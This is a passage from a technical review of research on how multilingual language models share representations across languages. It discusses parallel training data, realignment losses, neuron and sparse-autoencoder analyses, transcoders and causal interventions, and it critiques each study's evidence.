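Developers often add translated sentences to the training text, hoping to align languages better. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* tested this with four English–Finnish decoders of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of each model's training text.

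PWCCA similarity between translations peaked at about 0.7 in all four models. The table gives some of the other results. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its activation distinguishes that language from the other with an average precision of at least 0.9, and as neutral if it does little better than chance for both.

| | 0% pairs | 1% pairs | 2% pairs | 5% pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
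| Neurons specific to Finnish | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
| Neurons specific to English | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |
| Neutral neurons | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Coherence lost in Finnish continuations | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

For the last row, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of English stories and added a vector that made them continue in Finnish. Another language model rated the coherence of the continuations from 1 to 4. The loss is how much lower these ratings were than those for continuations of the same stories translated into Finnish, which needed no added vector. The loss should be small if the language can change without disturbing the content. It was almost exactly the same for the models with no pairs and with 5% pairs.

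The model without pairs had the most language-specific neurons, but the number didn't fall steadily as the share of pairs rose. With only one model for each share, this could be random variation. Pairs may have had an effect early in training, since the model with 5% pairs lost the least coherence during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps and the one without pairs lost the most.

The study is good evidence that placing sentences next to their translations adds little in the end. It is weaker evidence about translated content in general, because the researchers took 5% of the training text for all four models from the parallel corpora to keep the subject matter the same. The model without pairs may therefore have seen many sentences and their translations separately. A fifth model trained without any text from those corpora would show whether that helped.

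The study acknowledges that the ordinary web text may also have contained translations by accident. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) argued that foreign text in supposedly English corpora helps explain why English models can handle other languages. Such contamination is a more serious problem for claims about monolingual models, since even a little English might give a "German" model some knowledge of both languages.

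Zhou and colleagues checked for English contamination by running a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each training corpus. In the eight non-English corpora of their main analysis, at most 0.1% of lines were English. That is only about five lines per sample, so the true share could easily be twice as high, and a classifier that labels whole lines would miss English phrases within them. Still, contamination is unlikely to be the main cause of alignment. The smallest models showed some alignment after training on just 5 megabytes of text, which would include fewer than a thousand words of English at a rate of 0.1%. The Swahili corpus, used in a separate test, had 1.5% English lines.

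### How sharing develops during training

Limited capacity may still matter when a model learns several languages together. Recording 1,000 facts separately in 40 languages takes 40,000 entries, while recording each fact once takes 1,000, plus whatever the model needs to connect the facts to each language. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) propose in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* that models start with separate representations and merge them as space runs short. They cite Dufter and Schütze's (2020) observation that too many parameters may make a model less multilingual.

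To follow this process, they examined BLOOM-560M at several points during its training. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and used machine translation to collect sentences with and without each concept in the model's languages. For each concept and language, they found the 500 neurons whose activations best identified the sentences containing the concept.

Early in training, the model relied mostly on its first layers to identify concepts, probably by recognising particular words. The neurons for a concept in one language overlapped little with those in another. By step 400,000, two languages shared on average about 83 of the 500 neurons for a concept, whereas two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Most of the increase was in the middle layers, from about layer 10 to layer 17 of 24. BLOOM-7B1, more than ten times larger, showed the same trends.

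Vocabulary can't account for all of this sharing. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu aligned well with one another although each has its own script. Script still made a difference, since languages written in the Latin alphabet tended to align better with one another than with other languages.

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. They set the 500 neurons for a concept to the values they typically take in Spanish sentences about it, then let the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, setting the neurons for "earthquake" produced mainly Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but mostly in English. The neurons evidently still represented the concept but were much less tied to Spanish, so the model defaulted to English, the most common language in its training text.

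This is strong evidence that concepts become less tied to one language during training, but it doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason. Concepts could also become less tied to one language because reusing a representation is easier to learn, whatever the model's capacity. To find out, researchers would need to train models of different sizes on the same text and check whether the smaller ones share more. Stańczak and colleagues' earlier comparison of two sizes of XLM-R gave no clear answer.

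In the English–Finnish models, the number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at first but then rose for the rest of training. This rise is compatible with the seemingly opposite trend above, because the two findings concern different neurons and a model could develop more of both. Neurons that identify the language were mostly in the first and last layers, while those that identify a concept in several languages were mostly in the middle.

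Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, nevertheless concludes that decoders mainly learn their languages separately. His measure is the share of a classifier's uncertainty about the language that a representation removes:

$$I=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y\mid\varnothing)}.$$

Y is the language, X is the representation, and $H(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the uncertainty about the language without any input. The value is 0 if the representation gives no information about the language and 1 if it identifies the language with certainty. In BLOOM-1.7B and mGPT, the value rose with depth. But Riemenschneider and Frank found that language identification in the smaller BLOOM model became less accurate in the middle layers before recovering, so even this pattern may depend on the model or the test.

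Even a steady rise wouldn't rule out shared directions, as the two-dimensional example of French and English showed. Basirat also found that nouns, verbs and other parts of speech formed clusters within each language's region of the space. Such clusters would appear whether their arrangement was the same in every language or different in each. Training a probe on one language and testing it on another could distinguish these cases.

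## Does forcing representations into alignment improve transfer?

If shared representations cause transfer, bringing the vectors of translations closer together should improve it. This is called explicit realignment. Researchers either leave the model unchanged and fit a map from one language's vectors to another's, or train the model further with a loss that penalises the distance between translations. Early experiments with both methods reported gains, but later ones found that the gains depend heavily on the model, language and task.

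### Mapping contextual vectors

Schuster, Ram and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings, with Applications to Zero-shot Dependency Parsing*, trained a separate ELMo model for each language. ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, gives a word a different vector in every sentence, but fitting an orthogonal map from a dictionary requires one vector per word. They therefore averaged each word's vectors over many sentences, fitted the map on these averages, and applied it to the individual vectors. The average represents a word's vectors well because they lie close to it, at a mean cosine distance of 0.18, compared with 0.85 between the averages of different words.

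They then trained a parser on several languages and tested it on one it had not seen. It predicted both the right link and its type for 77.3% of words, averaged over six European languages, up from 70.5% for the best earlier system. However, the same parser reached 74.4% with aligned static embeddings, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on contextual vectors.

The separate ELMo models had no common directions, so they needed a map. mBERT's languages are already partly aligned, so a map has less misalignment to correct. A map is also less convenient for mBERT because, as *Cross-lingual Alignment vs Joint Training* (2019) points out, a map learned this way suits fixed representations but not fine-tuning.

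### Pulling translations together

Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, changed mBERT itself. They took up to 250,000 translated sentences per language from the European Parliament and used a word aligner to find matching words, such as "ate" and "gegessen" in "I ate the apple" and "Ich habe den Apfel gegessen". They then trained mBERT to reduce

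$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(i,j)}\|f(s_i)-f(t_j)\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\|f(t_j)-f_0(t_j)\|^2,$$

where $s_i$ is a word in the other language, $t_j$ is an English word, $f$ is the model during training and $f_0$ is the original mBERT. The first sum covers the matched pairs and the second covers every English word. Without the second sum, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every word the same vector. With it, the English vectors stay near their original positions and the other languages move towards them.

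The table gives accuracy on XNLI after fine-tuning on English. "Translated training" means fine-tuning the original mBERT on a machine translation of the English data into the test language. Retrieval is the percentage of words whose nearest vector in the other language, among 1,024 test sentences, belonged to the right word in the right sentence.

| Language | XNLI before (%) | XNLI after (%) | Translated training (%) | Retrieval before (%) | Retrieval after (%) |
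| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgarian | 68.7 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 19.5 | 50.7 |
| Greek | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 13.9 | 49.8 |
| German | 70.4 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 26.1 | 51.3 |
| French | 73.4 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 28.3 | 48.6 |
| Spanish | 74.5 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 32.5 | 51.0 |

XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average, and most in Bulgarian and Greek, the two languages whose retrieval improved most. A rotation fitted to the same kind of word pairs raised average retrieval only from 24.1% to 30.0% and did not improve average XNLI accuracy. Cao and colleagues concluded that the degree of alignment is "causally predictive" of transfer. That is a strong claim to base on five languages, particularly since Bulgarian and Greek also had the lowest XNLI scores to begin with. They also used development data in all the test languages to choose which version of each model to report, and that data would not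 be available in a true zero-shot setting.

### Testing whether the gains hold

Wu and Dredze (2020) pointed out in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* that the earlier improvements came from a single task and a single random seed. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples, and can affect the score. They fine-tuned every model with five seeds chosen in advance, on four tasks and nine languages, and selected models using only English development data. They also repeated the realignment with two collections of translations, one of them noisier, with about a million sentence pairs per language.

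Besides a rotation and a version of Cao's loss, they tested a contrastive loss, which compares a word's translation with other words:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(s,t)/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(\cos(s,v)/\tau)}.$$

Here t is the translation of s, v runs over t and the other words in the batch, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how much weight the other words most similar to s get. If the translation has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with s and two other words have 0.8, the loss is about 0.55. If the other two fall to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.04, even though the translation is no closer to s. The loss therefore depends on how close the translation is relative to the other words, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes by the word aligner.

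The next table gives results with the cleaner translations, averaged over the nine languages and five seeds.

| Model and realignment | XNLI | Named entities | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT, none | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, squared distance | 69.7 | 67.1 | 78.0 | 52.2 |
| mBERT, contrastive | 70.5 | 68.0 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
| XLM-R base, none | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
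| XLM-R base, squared distance | 75.7 | 65.7 | 81.3 | 56.2 |
| XLM-R base, contrastive | 76.1 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large, none | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

Most of the differences between methods were smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was mostly between 0.4 and 1.3 points. Contrastive training gave mBERT small gains in tagging and parsing, but no method reliably improved XLM-R base. Switching to XLM-R large, with no realignment, helped far more. Wu and Dredze concluded that larger models and more ordinary text are a better use of resources than realignment.

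This is strong evidence against a general benefit, but it doesn't directly refute Cao's result. Wu and Dredze did not test Bulgarian or Greek, and their version of the squared loss kept the model's parameters, rather than its English vectors, near their starting values. Five seeds are also too few to rule out small gains. For mBERT on XNLI, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about half a point.

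Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, suggests why the seeds matter so much. He gradually changed the parameters of a model fine-tuned on one language into those of a model fine-tuned on that language and a second one. Performance on the first language stayed high throughout, while performance on the second rose steadily. Many solutions therefore perform about equally well in English but differently in other languages, and training on English alone doesn't determine which one the model reaches.

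### When realignment helps

In *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions under which realignment works. They first compared alignment with transfer in four encoders, five languages and five seeds. At the last layer before fine-tuning, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.82 to 0.86 for strong alignment, which also counts competitors from the word's own language, and 0.51 to 0.69 for weak alignment. But these correlations combine easy and difficult languages with small and large models. For a given model and language, differences between seeds tended to weaken the pattern, so the correlation is poor evidence that changing alignment would change transfer.

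They then realigned the models with a contrastive loss and fine-tuned them on English. The scores below are averages over Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. DistilmBERT is a smaller, six-layer version of mBERT.

| Model | Tagging, before → after | Named entities, before → after | XNLI, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distilmBERT | 73.1 → 78.0 | 57.4 → 58.9 | 64.2 → 64.3 |
| mBERT | 74.3 → 78.2 | 62.2 → 62.7 | 69.7 → 68.7 |
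| XLM-R base | 78.8 → 79.9 | 60.4 → 63.9 | 74.0 → 72.7 |

The benefit was largest for tagging in a distant language. With realignment, DistilmBERT's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.5% in Arabic, slightly above XLM-R large without realignment (65.1%), but by only half a point in French. Similarly, in *AlignFreeze* (2025), realignment raised the score from 51.7 to 63.9 in Arabic but only from 86.6 to 87.8 in Catalan. The tagging results are the main evidence that smaller models benefit more, since XLM-R base gained the most on named entities.

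The source of the word pairs also mattered. Realignment left XLM-R base at 78.6% on tagging with pairs from FastAlign, the aligner that Wu and Dredze used, but brought it to 79.9% with pairs from a bilingual dictionary. Gaschi and colleagues suggest that the dictionary pairs contain fewer errors, or include more content words and fewer grammatical ones. Some of the earlier failures may therefore be due to poor word pairs.

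They also found that fine-tuning for tagging destroyed most of the alignment in the last layer of the two smallest models, while fine-tuning on XNLI increased it. This difference might explain why realignment helps tagging most. But if realignment helped mainly by offsetting that loss, it should work better during fine-tuning than beforehand. For tagging in distilmBERT, the two gave almost the same average, 77.9% and 78.0%.

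### Alignment losses in decoder models

Forcing a decoder's last layers into alignment could interfere with the output language. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead applied a contrastive loss to the middle layer. They averaged the vectors of each sentence and alternated between aligning translations and training the model on a task. For one task, slot filling (extracting details such as times and places from a request), they trained Llama 3 8B in five languages and tested it on 15 others. The alignment steps paired English with five languages in which an earlier model had done poorly, using only a few hundred sentence pairs for the languages with little data.

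In Llama 3, the share of translations found by retrieval rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, but the average F1 score across the 15 languages rose only from 60.2 to 61.7. The five aligned languages gained 3.8 points and the other ten about 0.4. In Qwen2.5 7B, the F1 score rose from 53.5 to 55.3 even though retrieval didn't improve (20.9% before, 20.5% after). Something other than closer sentence vectors must explain at least that gain, perhaps the additional text in the weaker languages. Training on the same sentences without the alignment loss would test this.

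The choice of layer mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Aligning layer 32, the last, gave an F1 of 62.0, slightly above the 61.7 for layer 16, but its gains were less even across languages. Aligning layer 8 reduced F1 to 58.0. For translation, layer 16, the middle layer, did best by a small margin.

Other methods build alignment into further pretraining, as in *AlignX* (2025), or steer a finished model by adding a vector to its representations. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that the link between alignment and performance appears causal, because steering towards shared representations improves multilingual performance. The size of the effect varies. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) found that steering Gemma 12B towards English raised its score on a test of general knowledge in six languages by only 0.3 points, while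 middle-layer alignment raised it by 2.3.

### Why a closer fit may not help

Realignment may change parts of the representation that the task ignores. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the shift between English and French would greatly improve strong alignment but not transfer, because the English number probe already had a perfect score on French. For the rotated language C, realignment would raise the probe's score from 50% to 100%. If this explanation is right, transfer will improve only when the loss changes directions that the task uses, regardless of how much retrieval improves.

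Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested whether forcing alignment improves transfer in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained XLM-R base on parallel text in four language pairs, such as German–English and Japanese–Kazakh. One objective pulled translated sentences together, another pulled tokens towards the words of both sentences, and a third was ordinary masked-word prediction. Then, using English data, they either fine-tuned the whole model or trained only a linear classifier on the frozen model, which amounts to zero-shot probe transfer. The table gives accuracy in nine other languages and the range of changes, in percentage points, across the four language pairs.

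| Training on parallel text | Tagging, probe | Tagging, fine-tuned | Sentence topic, probe | Sentence topic, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | 72% | 72% | 88% |
| Masked words only | +6 to +10 | −2 to +2 | −4 to +2 | 0 to +1 |
| Sentence alignment only | +1 to +4 | +1 to +2 | +10 to +15 | −1 to 0 |
| Token alignment only | −9 to +1 | −3 to +1 | −20 to −6 | −4 to −2 |

Aligning sentences greatly improved the sentence probe but did little for tagging, as the explanation implies. The tagging probe gained most from masked-word prediction, which has no alignment loss. Almost all the gains disappeared with full fine-tuning, presumably because fine-tuning alone is enough to extract the relevant information. Even the large gain for the sentence probe may not be specifically cross-lingual. Aligning Japanese with Kazakh helped nearly as much as aligning German with English,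 so the training may simply have produced better sentence vectors. Comparing English scores before and after alignment would help test this.

Veitsman and colleagues also compared the gradients of the alignment and task objectives, which are the directions in which each would change the model's parameters. The two gradients were often nearly perpendicular. The researchers describe this as a potential conflict, but a small step perpendicular to the task's gradient should leave the task's loss almost unchanged. Alignment therefore seems irrelevant to the task rather than in conflict with it, though nearly perpendicular directions are also common by chance.

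Alignment can also remove useful information. Spanish "rojo" and "roja" both correspond to "red", so a loss that pulls them towards English doesn't reward the model for preserving their gender. If alignment is removing such information, in-language scores should fall too, especially on tasks where the right answer depends on the language. Han and colleagues tested this with questions about everyday life in particular countries. They removed the country's name, so the correct answer to a question in Greek about the emergency number was Greece's number. All four of their alignment methods lowered accuracy on these questions. The largest drop, 3.4 points, came from a method that trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. The same method had raised general knowledge scores by 1.9 points.

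The drop is evidence that alignment does real damage, although the test assumes that a question in Spanish comes from Spain. Some of the damage may come from training on instructions translated from English, but ordinary training on such instructions caused the smallest drop, so the stronger methods seem to do further damage of their own. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) aligns mixtures of word senses instead of whole hidden states, which might preserve more of what differs between languages.

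The third possibility is that strong models already align many languages well enough. In that case, the gains should be largest for distant languages, weak models and languages with little training text. Gaschi's results for Arabic fit this prediction. So do those of Liu and Niehues, who found that the average gain in transfer fell from 1.5 points to 0.2 when they aligned English with Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese instead of with the five weaker languages.

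Poor initial transfer doesn't guarantee that alignment will help much, though. When Cao and colleagues aligned representations using 20,000 sentence pairs per language, XNLI accuracy rose by only 0.7 points in Arabic and 0.9 in Chinese, although training on translated data scored 5 to 6 points above the original zero-shot results in both. *mOthello* reports that aligned representations weren't enough for transfer in the small models trained on Othello, but that transfer emerged when training also gave the languages a common output space. Aligned inputs may therefore help little if the model still has to learn separately how to produce the answer in each language.

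## Does the model use the shared features that probes find?

A probe for grammatical number could transfer perfectly from English to Turkish even if the direction it uses has no effect on any later layer. The model might encode number along that direction as a by-product and choose verb forms in some other way. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) adds that a powerful probe may simply learn the task from its training data.

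An intervention can test whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds. If it does, moving the vector for "doctor" along that direction towards the plural should make "observe" more probable and "observes" less probable. If the same change also affects the verb in Spanish, the model's predictions depend on that direction in both languages.

### Agreement neurons

Mueller and colleagues intervened on one neuron (an entry of the vector) at a time in mBERT and the decoder XGLM-564M. For a singular prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", they computed how strongly the model preferred the wrong verb form:

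$$y=\frac{p(\text{observe})}{p(\text{observes})}.$$

They then set one neuron to the value it takes when the subject is "The doctors", kept the others as they were, and measured the relative change in y. For example, if y rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the neuron's effect is 0.5/0.2 − 1 = 1.5. For each language and sentence type, they compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects.

In XGLM, the top neurons for different languages overlapped significantly more than chance, although most were still specific to one language. In mBERT, most of the overlaps were not significant, even though Stańczak and colleagues' probes had found shared neurons for grammatical number in 40% of language pairs. The shared neurons in XGLM seem to contribute to agreement in general, since the overlap between languages was no greater for the same type of sentence than for different types.

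Thirty neurons may be too few to detect a shared mechanism. In XGLM, when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, changing each additional group of neurons almost always increased the effect. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, small differences between languages could put different neurons in the top 30 even if the languages share an overall direction.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a shared direction in Gemma 2B for the subject's number (singular or plural). In both English and Spanish, one attention head adds a signal for number to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A small set of neurons in the last feed-forward layers then responds to the signal. Changing a Spanish sentence's representation along the direction found in English flipped the number of the verb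 the model predicted.

The same head does the same job in both languages, which is good evidence of shared computation. However, English and Spanish mark number in similar ways. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) also includes languages such as Swedish, whose present-tense verbs don't change with the subject, so a component that tracks the subject's number in Swedish can't be there to determine the verb's form.

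### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are also hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes a model's vectors using a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns to reconstruct each vector x as

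$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\varepsilon(x),$$

where b is a constant vector, $v_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i(x)$ is its activation and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the remaining error. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the English singular was at (−1, 0) and the plural at (1, 0), with the French words 3 units above them. If b is (−1, 0), an SAE could use one feature for "plural", pointing along the x-axis, and another for "French", pointing along the y-axis. The French plural would then be b + 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1), and the two languages would share the plural feature. But SAE training favours having few active features, and a single feature pointing from b to (1, 3) could also represent the French plural. The SAE might therefore learn a separate feature for French plurals even though both languages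 encode number along the same axis, so counting shared features can underestimate how much the languages share.

The study trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. It also trained a probe for each grammatical category in each language. It then found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe, using integrated gradients, as in the search for knowledge neurons. For some categories, two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, or half of the distinct features in the two sets combined. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it.

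The researchers also compared features across categories and found an average overlap of 13.9%, which helps rule out the possibility that the shared features are relevant to everything. The overlap between "singular" and "masculine" was higher, at 40.6%, probably because many word forms mark both.

Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The probes depended on shared features, but the researchers had selected those features for their influence on the same probes. Neither the selection nor the test involved the model's output, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the features.

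The study's steering test is better evidence that the model uses these features. The researchers had Llama-3-8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one multilingual feature at a multiple of its highest normal activation. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely affected other grammatical categories. For some categories one feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to tune the activation for each category and language. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote.

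### Features that recur without a clear role

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that make Gemma 2 2B start translating. They used four combinations of source, target and instruction language, including Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions, and found 22 features that were regularly active in all four. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

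Only one of the 22 features consistently helped translation. Doubling it raised the translation score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Doubling it also improved translation in all 23 language combinations the researchers eventually tested. The other features had small or inconsistent effects, or harmed translation when doubled.

The researchers also found 22 recurring features in Gemma 3 4B, and again concluded that only one was a switch. For this model, the conclusion depends on how large an effect they require, because doubling any one of six other features also improved translation in all four combinations and removing it harmed translation, though by smaller amounts. Doubling or removing another feature, in layer 12, harmed translation. Removing it lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, so the model evidently depends on it in every combination,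 even though it isn't a switch. Recurrence is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular role, but a feature without that role can still be important.

### Are shared features interchangeable?

A feature can also be active in two languages but take different values in each. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether swapping the values disrupts the model. They had five models solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. For each pair of languages, they replaced the values of the features active in both solutions with those from the other language. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token prediction per feature swapped.

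For each layer, they trained a second SAE with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar feature activations for solutions to the same problem. This made the languages' features more similar by CKA at nearly every layer, but didn't always make them more interchangeable.

| Model | Active features shared by two languages, ordinary SAE (%) | Layers where the contrastive SAE reduced disruption per feature |
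| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96 | 0 of 16 |

Gemma is the clearest example of how two languages can share features without those features being interchangeable. Even with the ordinary SAE, where two languages shared about 90% of their active features, swapping feature values between the languages changed the model's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

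Dividing disruption by the number of swapped features can make the contrastive SAE look better than it is, because it usually has more features to swap. At layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, disruption per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, but the average number of swapped features rose from about 19 to 47. Total disruption therefore increased, and the most likely token changed 30.0% of the time, up from 25.8%. The overall result for Qwen still seems sound, since the most likely token changed less often with the contrastive SAE in 21 of 25 layers.

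Some of the disruption may have nothing to do with language. The models solved each problem separately in each language, and Bogdanov and Huang matched positions by counting tokens back from the end of the reasoning. Two matched tokens could therefore belong to different steps of the solution. Swapping features between two independent solutions in the same language would show how much disruption this mismatch causes. The most consistently shared features also tended to mark the ends of sentences or the start of the answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether the models share the reasoning itself across languages.

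### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes the vectors at one layer, which makes it hard to follow a computation through the model. A transcoder instead uses sparse features to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$z_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h_\ell+b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}),\qquad \hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell+b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}.$$

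Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward network at layer ℓ, $z_\ell$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output at layer ℓ′. Researchers can then estimate how strongly each feature influences later features and the final prediction, and draw the strongest links as an attribution graph.

Anthropic used this method in 2025 to trace multilingual circuits in Claude. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, cite that work for the ideas that some early features indicate the output language in particular contexts and that English is the default output language.

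Harrasse and colleagues trained their own small models so that they could control the mix of languages. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up 20% to 90% of it. They used entropy to measure how evenly each transcoder feature's activations were spread across the languages. The middle layers had the most multilingual features in every mixture. Another model, trained without English on equal amounts of the other four languages, showed the same pattern.

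They conclude that the shared space is "an architectural property rather than a consequence of language dominance". The model without English supports the claim that language dominance isn't the cause. The claim that architecture is the cause is harder to accept, because all their models were transformers and the pattern didn't appear in a smaller model with four layers.

High entropy also doesn't show what a feature does, since a feature that responded to full stops would score highly too. The attribution graphs are more informative because they connect multilingual features in the middle layers to the prediction of a particular word, such as the one that completes "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four". However, these graphs are approximations computed with the attention patterns held fixed.

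In their main interventions, Harrasse and colleagues removed one language's features from the late layers and added another's. The right word in the new language rose in the model's rankings, but making it the top prediction usually required further changes. The interventions show that the late features help determine the output language, but they don't test whether the model uses the shared features in the middle layers.

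### Distributed alignment search

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided sparse autoencoder features. Earlier studies had found interpretable features even in untrained networks, and had found that retraining an autoencoder changes its features. An interpretable feature may therefore not be something the model learned, and the number of features two languages share may vary between the autoencoder's training runs. Successful steering is less open to these objections, because it changes the model's output regardless of how researchers found the direction.

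Boguraev and colleagues instead looked for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet", which requires "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which requires "are". Let b be the first sentence's vector at some token and layer, and s the second sentence's vector at the same place. For a direction a of length 1, the intervention replaces b with

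$$b'=b+(a\cdot s-a\cdot b)\,a.$$

This gives b the same position as s along a, without changing b in any direction perpendicular to a. For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 8), then a · b = 2 and a · s = 7, so b′ = (2, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The position along a changes from 2 to 7, while the position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts the direction a until the replacement makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". A probe's direction only has to distinguish the two sentences. Boguraev and colleagues trained directions for three constructions.

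| Construction | First input and continuation | Second input and continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number agreement | The man near the cabinet **is** | The men near the cabinet **are** |
| Pronoun gender | James lied because **he** | Mary lied because **she** |
| Filler–gap | I know that she saw **the** | I know what she saw **.** |

In the filler–gap construction, "what" is already the object of "saw", so the sentence can end after the verb. The study covered four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and 15 languages, seven of them in all three constructions. The researchers trained each direction on one language and tested it on 100 new sentence pairs in each of the others.

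The directions transferred between languages significantly better than the controls in every model and construction. One control kept the same sentences but replaced the continuations with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". Another applied each direction to a different construction. Transfer weakened as the syntactic distance between languages increased, and this effect was significant at all nine sentence positions analysed. Model size had no significant effect on its own.

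The researchers also found that some languages, which they call hubs, were good both as sources and as targets of transfer. Hubs tended to be typologically similar to the other languages in the sample. The researchers concluded that the amount of training text in a language has little effect on how much of a hub it is. In mGPT, the only model they could check, the correlation between the two was 0.23 for number agreement and 0.20 for filler–gap sentences, but 0.72 for pronoun gender. The 7 to 13 languages tested per construction are too few to rule out an effect.

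### Grammar or translation?

Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that a direction might only connect words with their translations, because the sentences in different languages are close translations. A direction that separates "man" from "men" could also separate Italian "uomo" from "uomini" without encoding anything about agreement.

They give two reasons to reject this. First, the directions still worked when the continuations were grammatical words that had not appeared in training. This is fairly convincing for number agreement and filler–gap sentences, but they couldn't find suitable alternative words for the pronouns. Second, transfer declined with typological distance, which they would not expect from a translation direction. This reason is weak because Zhou and colleagues found that translations align less well between typologically distant languages, so a translation direction could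 show the same decline.

The positions where transfer succeeded are better evidence. The word "near" is the same in both agreement sentences, but directions trained at that position also changed the verb in other languages. The representation there must contain information from earlier in the sentence, so the direction isn't just a translation of "near".

That information could still be about meaning rather than grammar. Translation preserves whether a sentence is about one man or several, or about a man or a woman, and a model could use this to choose the verb or pronoun. The filler–gap sentences are harder to explain this way, because whether "saw" still needs an object depends on the structure of the sentence. Transfer at the verb in these sentences is probably the study's best evidence for shared syntax, although the researchers could test it in only five languages, all European.

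## Is there an interlingua, or does English serve as the pivot?

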